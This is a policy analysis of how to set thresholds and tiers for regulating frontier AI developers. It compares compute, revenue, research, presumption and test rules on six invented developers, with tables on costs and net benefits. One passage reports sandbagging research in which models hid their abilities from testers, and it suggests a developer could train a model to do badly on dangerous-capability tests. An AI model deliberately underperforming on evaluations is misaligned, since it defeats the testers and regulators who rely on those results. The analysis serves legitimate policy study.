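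A federal law could make the state's choice irrelevant. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, separate from the Great American AI Act. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The government could block a model only through a court, and only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Safety advocates attacked the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised in October to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

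### Thresholds that move by themselves

Legislators can reduce the need for repeated amendments by writing a rule for how the threshold changes. The simplest rule ties the threshold to an index. American food safety law, for example, raises its sales limits with inflation. This works because statisticians measure prices every month and people generally agree on which way the limits should move.

A compute threshold could rise as computation gets cheaper or fall as training becomes more efficient. To keep covering the same level of ability, legislators would use the second index:

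T(t) = T(0)/g^t,

where g is the yearly improvement in training efficiency and t is the number of years.

A third possibility is a relative threshold, set at a fixed fraction of the largest training run so far. This threshold rises with the largest run, so the law stays focused on the leading models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028.

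The table compares these rules over three years. Under its assumptions, the threshold starts at 10^26 operations in 2026, when the largest run uses 10^27. The largest run then grows fourfold each year, training efficiency triples each year, and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. The last column gives the compute a developer would have needed in 2026 to match a model trained at the 2029 threshold.

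| Rule | Threshold in 2029 (FLOP) | 2026 compute for the same ability (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Indexed to the cost of computation | 2.7 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^27 |
| Indexed to training efficiency | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
| One-tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^29 |

The four rules start at the same number and diverge by a factor of up to 1,700. Under the fixed number, a developer in 2029 could train a model stronger than any that existed in 2026 without crossing the threshold, even though the law would cover many more models. The relative threshold would exempt even far stronger models. It suits a law meant to find new dangers at the frontier, but not one meant to keep safeguards on dangers already found.

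Each moving threshold also depends on a number that somebody has to measure. Estimates of g range from 2 to 6 a year. After three years, the efficiency index would give a threshold of 1.25 × 10^25 if g is 2 and 4.6 × 10^23 if g is 6. Developers and regulators would have good reason to dispute which estimate to use, since the two thresholds differ by a factor of 27.

To set a relative threshold, a regulator must know the size of the largest training run, which its developer may keep secret. One company can also change the duties of all the others. If the leader trained a model with 10^28 operations while its competitors stayed at 10^27, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would rise from 10^26 to 10^27, and none of the competitors' models would exceed it. A regulator could prevent such jumps by using the median of the five largest developers' biggest runs. It could also publish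 the threshold each January and apply it for the whole year, so that developers know their duties before they start training.

A threshold based on what each model can do avoids the guesswork about efficiency. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a definition based on abilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. This would match the threshold much more closely to risk. But because nobody can test a model before it exists, legislators would still need another trigger for duties during training, and regulators would need some way to find the models worth testing.

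The measurement problem is least serious for a default rule that applies only when officials fail to act. A legislature that wants to keep covering a known level of ability could let an agency reset the compute threshold every year, and have the threshold halve in any year the agency makes no decision. Halving follows the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, so it would probably lower the threshold too slowly. But developers could calculate the default threshold years in advance, and an agency that thought it too strict would have to publish a better number.

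## A worked comparison of tiers for AI developers

The table below applies five kinds of rule found in recent laws and bills to six invented AI developers. The rules determine which developers have full duties, meaning a safety framework, outside evaluation and incident reports. Each developer's model either has or lacks a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a virus. Developer C distilled its model from a stronger one. Developer D's model is inefficient, so it can do little for the compute it used.

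- **Compute rule:** full duties apply to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, California's line for a frontier developer.
- **Revenue rule:** the developer must also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as California requires for its heaviest duties.
- **Research rule:** the developer must spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and have trained a model above 10^25 operations, as in SB 27.
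- **Presumption rule:** full duties apply above 10^25 operations unless the developer shows that its model is harmless, and the regulator can designate models below that line. This resembles the EU's AI Act.
- **Test rule:** anyone with a distilled model or one above 10^25 operations must notify the regulator and have the model tested. Full duties apply only if the test finds a dangerous capability.

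| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly research | Dangerous? | Compute rule | Revenue rule | Research rule | Presumption rule | Test rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^27 | $20bn | $15bn | Yes | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | None | $2bn | Yes | Full | None | Full | Full | Full |
| C | 8 × 10^24 | $50m | $100m | Yes | None | None | None | None unless designated | Full |
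| D | 2 × 10^26 | $40bn | $600m | No | Full | Full | None | Full unless rebutted | Notice and test |
| E | 5 × 10^25 | $300m | $400m | Yes | None | None | None | Full | Full |
| F | 2 × 10^25 | $30m | $80m | No | None | None | None | Full unless rebutted | Notice and test |
| *Dangerous developers missed* | | | | | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1, or 0 after designation | 0 |
| *Harmless developers covered* | | | | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, or 0 after rebuttal | 0 |

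The compute rule makes three errors. Adding a revenue test makes it worse, because the rule then exempts B, which is dangerous but sells nothing, and still covers D, which earns most of its $40 billion from other business. The research rule makes only two errors because D happens to spend less than $1 billion on research. The presumption rule starts with three errors and can correct all of them. The test rule makes none if the tests are accurate, although D and F still have to give notice and submit to a test.

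### Graduated duties in existing proposals

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines several of these rules. Every developer with a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when releasing it. A large developer would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. A developer would count as large if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. If its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its spending exceeded $10 billion, a licensed verifier would also assess it at least every six months.

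If the six developers' yearly figures stay the same for three years, A is in the top tier and D is in the middle one. B spends $6 billion over the period but has no revenue, so it has only the basic duties. C, E and F have no duties. E's $900 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending meet both financial tests for a large developer, so only the compute threshold exempts it.

The bill would not let officials correct this. It requires them to choose thresholds that cover the developers who present catastrophic risk and exclude those who don't, but it only lets them raise the thresholds. Raising the spending threshold to $2 billion would free D from the audit, but no increase would bring in E.

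Other proposals would base the tiers on what models can do. During the negotiations over the AI Act, Google (2023) argued that any additional tier should depend on tested capabilities rather than compute or the number of users. Google had an interest in the outcome as a developer, and it wanted voluntary codes to determine the tests and the resulting safeguards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed matching safeguards to standard tiers of risk. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

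In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a basic audit for all developers of frontier AI and a deeper one, with more access to confidential information, for the leading developers. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. D would need no audit if its model had fallen more than a year behind, however much compute it used, while C and E would need one if their models were within a year of the best. A definition based on general ability can miss a specialised biology model, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds could be added for particular dangers.

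### What notices and full duties cost

Rough estimates of compliance costs suggest that a notice costs far less than full duties. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers above the 2023 executive order's threshold should report every quarter. Rinehart (2025) reports in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups called this much too low. Rinehart asked three language models to estimate the first year's work, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. At $100 an hour, about the lawyer's wage given in the article, that work would cost $28,000 to $114,000.

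Rinehart used the same method for New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), which gave estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. These estimates apply to the June 2025 version of the bill, which still required independent audits. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but official estimates can also be badly wrong. Rinehart cites a review by Congress's audit office which found that one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million.

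Evaluations cost more than paperwork. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest draft of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

| Cost per model | 10^24 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
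| Total | about €824,000 | about €1.4 million |

A hundredfold increase in compute raises the cost by only about 70%, so most of it is fixed. The Future Society puts it at 1.34% of the investment in the smaller model and 0.07% in the larger one, and concludes that even stricter rules would not hinder innovation. These percentages are low partly because the investment includes buying the chips, which brings the total for the larger model to €2 billion. The €1.4 million cost for that model is about 2% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for chip time alone.

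*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs. For a €2 billion model, 17% would be €340 million, over 200 times The Future Society's figure, so a percentage that high is plausible only for much smaller projects.

These costs may fall as AI systems do more of the work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) suggests writing laws whose duties begin only when AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. That would help a company like F, for which a few hundred hours of paperwork is a burden. But a dangerous capability could arrive before the tools do, and some duties, such as guarding a data centre, are physical.

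### What capability tests cost and how reliable they are

Running an automated test is cheap. *AutoformBench* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, cost $125,606 to run on nine models, or about $14,000 each. *EarthVerse* (2026), an earth science benchmark, cost between $43 and $3,272 per model. Neither tests for dangerous capabilities, but automated questions about viruses or hacking should cost a similar amount to run. Most of the cost of a serious evaluation is expert time, because specialists have to write the tasks, get the best performance out of the model and interpret the results.

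Saving money on the tests can also hide a capability. In *AutoformBench*, 62% of the spending went to runs that failed. A tester who stops after a few failures saves most of that money, but may miss a capability that appears only after many attempts.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues mention the American limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products. Any competent laboratory can check whether a toy exceeds it. AI testers have no agreed unit for a model's ability to help make a weapon, and Bommasani and colleagues consider it an open question which tests are trustworthy enough to use in law.

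A model may also perform worse on a test than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment in which one team prepared models, some of which hid their abilities, and a team of testers tried to identify which ones did. In the first phase, the testers read transcripts, tried different prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They misjudged all but one of the models. This shows that a developer who wants to pass a test by hiding a model's abilities may be able to. It isn't an error rate for ordinary models, because the first team set out to fool the testers.

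Testers also depend on the developers they test. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, and an evaluator who publishes harsh findings risks losing access to the next model. An audit that could rule out serious deception by the company is not yet technically feasible. A law could require access and have the regulator choose and pay the testers, which would remove some of the pressure to be lenient.

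### What the presumption and test rules require of the regulator

Under the presumption rule, the regulator has to judge D's and F's evidence that their models are harmless, and also find C. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically skilled officials could grant exemptions like D's and F's quickly. Finding C is harder, because it means screening many models below 10^25 operations.

The test rule requires six tests instead of a search, and finding enough people to run them would be difficult. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest employers, has just over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. If an evaluation takes five people three months, as The Future Society assumed for a developer's own evaluation, 100 people doing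 nothing else could complete 80 a year. Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030, and the test rule would cover even more because it starts at 10^25. The regulator would have to start with automated tests and reserve the experts for models that do well on them.

The test rule also relies on C to report that it distilled its model. Bommasani and colleagues warn about laws that let companies decide for themselves whether they are covered, citing an earlier New York AI law that had widespread "null compliance". If C used A's model as the teacher, C's queries ran on A's servers, so A may have noticed a customer requesting billions of words. The regulator could require A to report such customers. That requirement would not help if C had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own chips.

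### How C, E and F might react

*C, the distiller.* C can ignore the compute, revenue and research rules. Under the presumption rule, its best strategy is to avoid attention by keeping its next model under 10^25 operations, which leaves room for a training run 25% larger than its last, and by not publishing test scores that would support designation. Under the test rule, C might argue that its model isn't distilled, because it bought the training data from another company or collected it from websites where people had posted a stronger model's answers. The law therefore has to state how much of a stronger model's output makes a model distilled, and count output obtained through third parties.

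The compute rule gives E, the mid-sized developer, a reason to keep its next training run just below 10^26, which is still almost twice the size of its current one. Better algorithms could make the new model much more dangerous, and E would still have no duties. Under the presumption rule, E might seek an exemption. The EU's standard could allow one if E showed that its model is weaker than A's, even though E's model is dangerous. Under the test rule, E's most useful response would be to remove the dangerous capability, for example by leaving papers on viruses out of the training data, and its most harmful would be to train the model to do badly on the tests.

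F, the small harmless developer, would have to pay for tests under both the presumption and test rules. If notice and testing cost $500,000, F would spend 1.7% of its revenue on them. F could avoid the expense by halving its training run to just under 10^25 operations, but its product would be weaker. Distilling a stronger model would let F use less compute without losing quality, and under the presumption rule it would free F from all its duties. But the distilled model might pick up a dangerous capability from the stronger one, in which case the rule would have turned a harmless developer into one like C. The test rule doesn't create this incentive, because it covers distilled models of any size.

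E and F could also try to report lower totals without using less compute, for example by leaving out some of the runs that contributed to the final model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses to build a model, which would close this loophole.

### How the ranking changes

To compare the rules in dollars, suppose that full duties cost each developer $2 million a year, somewhat more than the estimates above. Suppose also that they prevent $20 million of expected harm a year at a dangerous developer, equivalent to cutting the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. Notice and testing cost $500,000 for each developer tested, and designating C costs the regulator another $1 million. Developers do not change their behaviour, except that E seeks an exemption when tests are unreliable.

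The table gives each rule's net benefit in millions of dollars a year. The compute rule, for example, prevents $40 million of harm at A and B and costs $6 million at A, B and D, for a net benefit of $34 million.

| Rule | Accurate tests | Tests miss a fifth of dangerous models | Full duties cost ten times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 34 | 34 | −20 |
| Revenue | 16 | 16 | −20 |
| Research | 36 | 36 | 0 |
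| Presumption, if the regulator overlooks C | 53 | 49 | −1 |
| Presumption, if the regulator tries to designate C | 70 | 62 | −2 |
| Test | 69 | 55 | −3 |

If tests miss a fifth of dangerous models, the test rule's performance falls the most, because all four dangerous developers have a one-in-five chance of escaping full duties. Under the presumption rule, A and B keep full duties because neither could plausibly claim to be harmless, so only C and E could escape through a faulty test. For the presumption rule to match the test rule, the regulator needs a 94% chance of spotting a developer like C if tests are accurate, but only a 43% chance if they miss a fifth.

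A legislature could combine the two rules by presuming that models above 10^26 operations are dangerous and testing both distilled models and models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If the tests miss a fifth of dangerous models, the combination yields $63 million, and the regulator doesn't have to search for C.

The averages also do not show that if every evaluator uses the same tests, a danger those tests miss could go unnoticed at all four developers at once.

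*More expensive duties.* If full duties cost $20 million a year, they cost as much as the harm they prevent at a dangerous developer. The research rule then ranks first because it covers no harmless developers and has no testing costs, but having no rule would be just as good. This reversal depends on the harm being small. If full duties prevented $100 million of harm at each dangerous developer, the test rule would yield $317 million and the research rule $160 million, restoring the original order.

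Duties that expensive would also make C, E and F react more strongly. Full duties would cost C 4% of its revenue at $2 million a year and 40% at $20 million. At the higher cost, C might close, move abroad or hide what it had built. The same increase would raise A's cost from 0.01% of its revenue to 0.1%.

*More harmless developers.* Only two of the six developers are harmless, and the real share is probably much higher. Each additional developer like F costs $500,000 under the test rule and nothing under the research rule. With accurate tests and $2 million duties, 66 more such developers would eliminate the test rule's $33 million advantage. A duty to report every distilled model could easily cover that many more. Legislators could exclude most of them by setting a minimum distillation cost, such as the $5 million in New York's original law, but a minimum that high would also exempt anyone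 who copied a dangerous capability for less.
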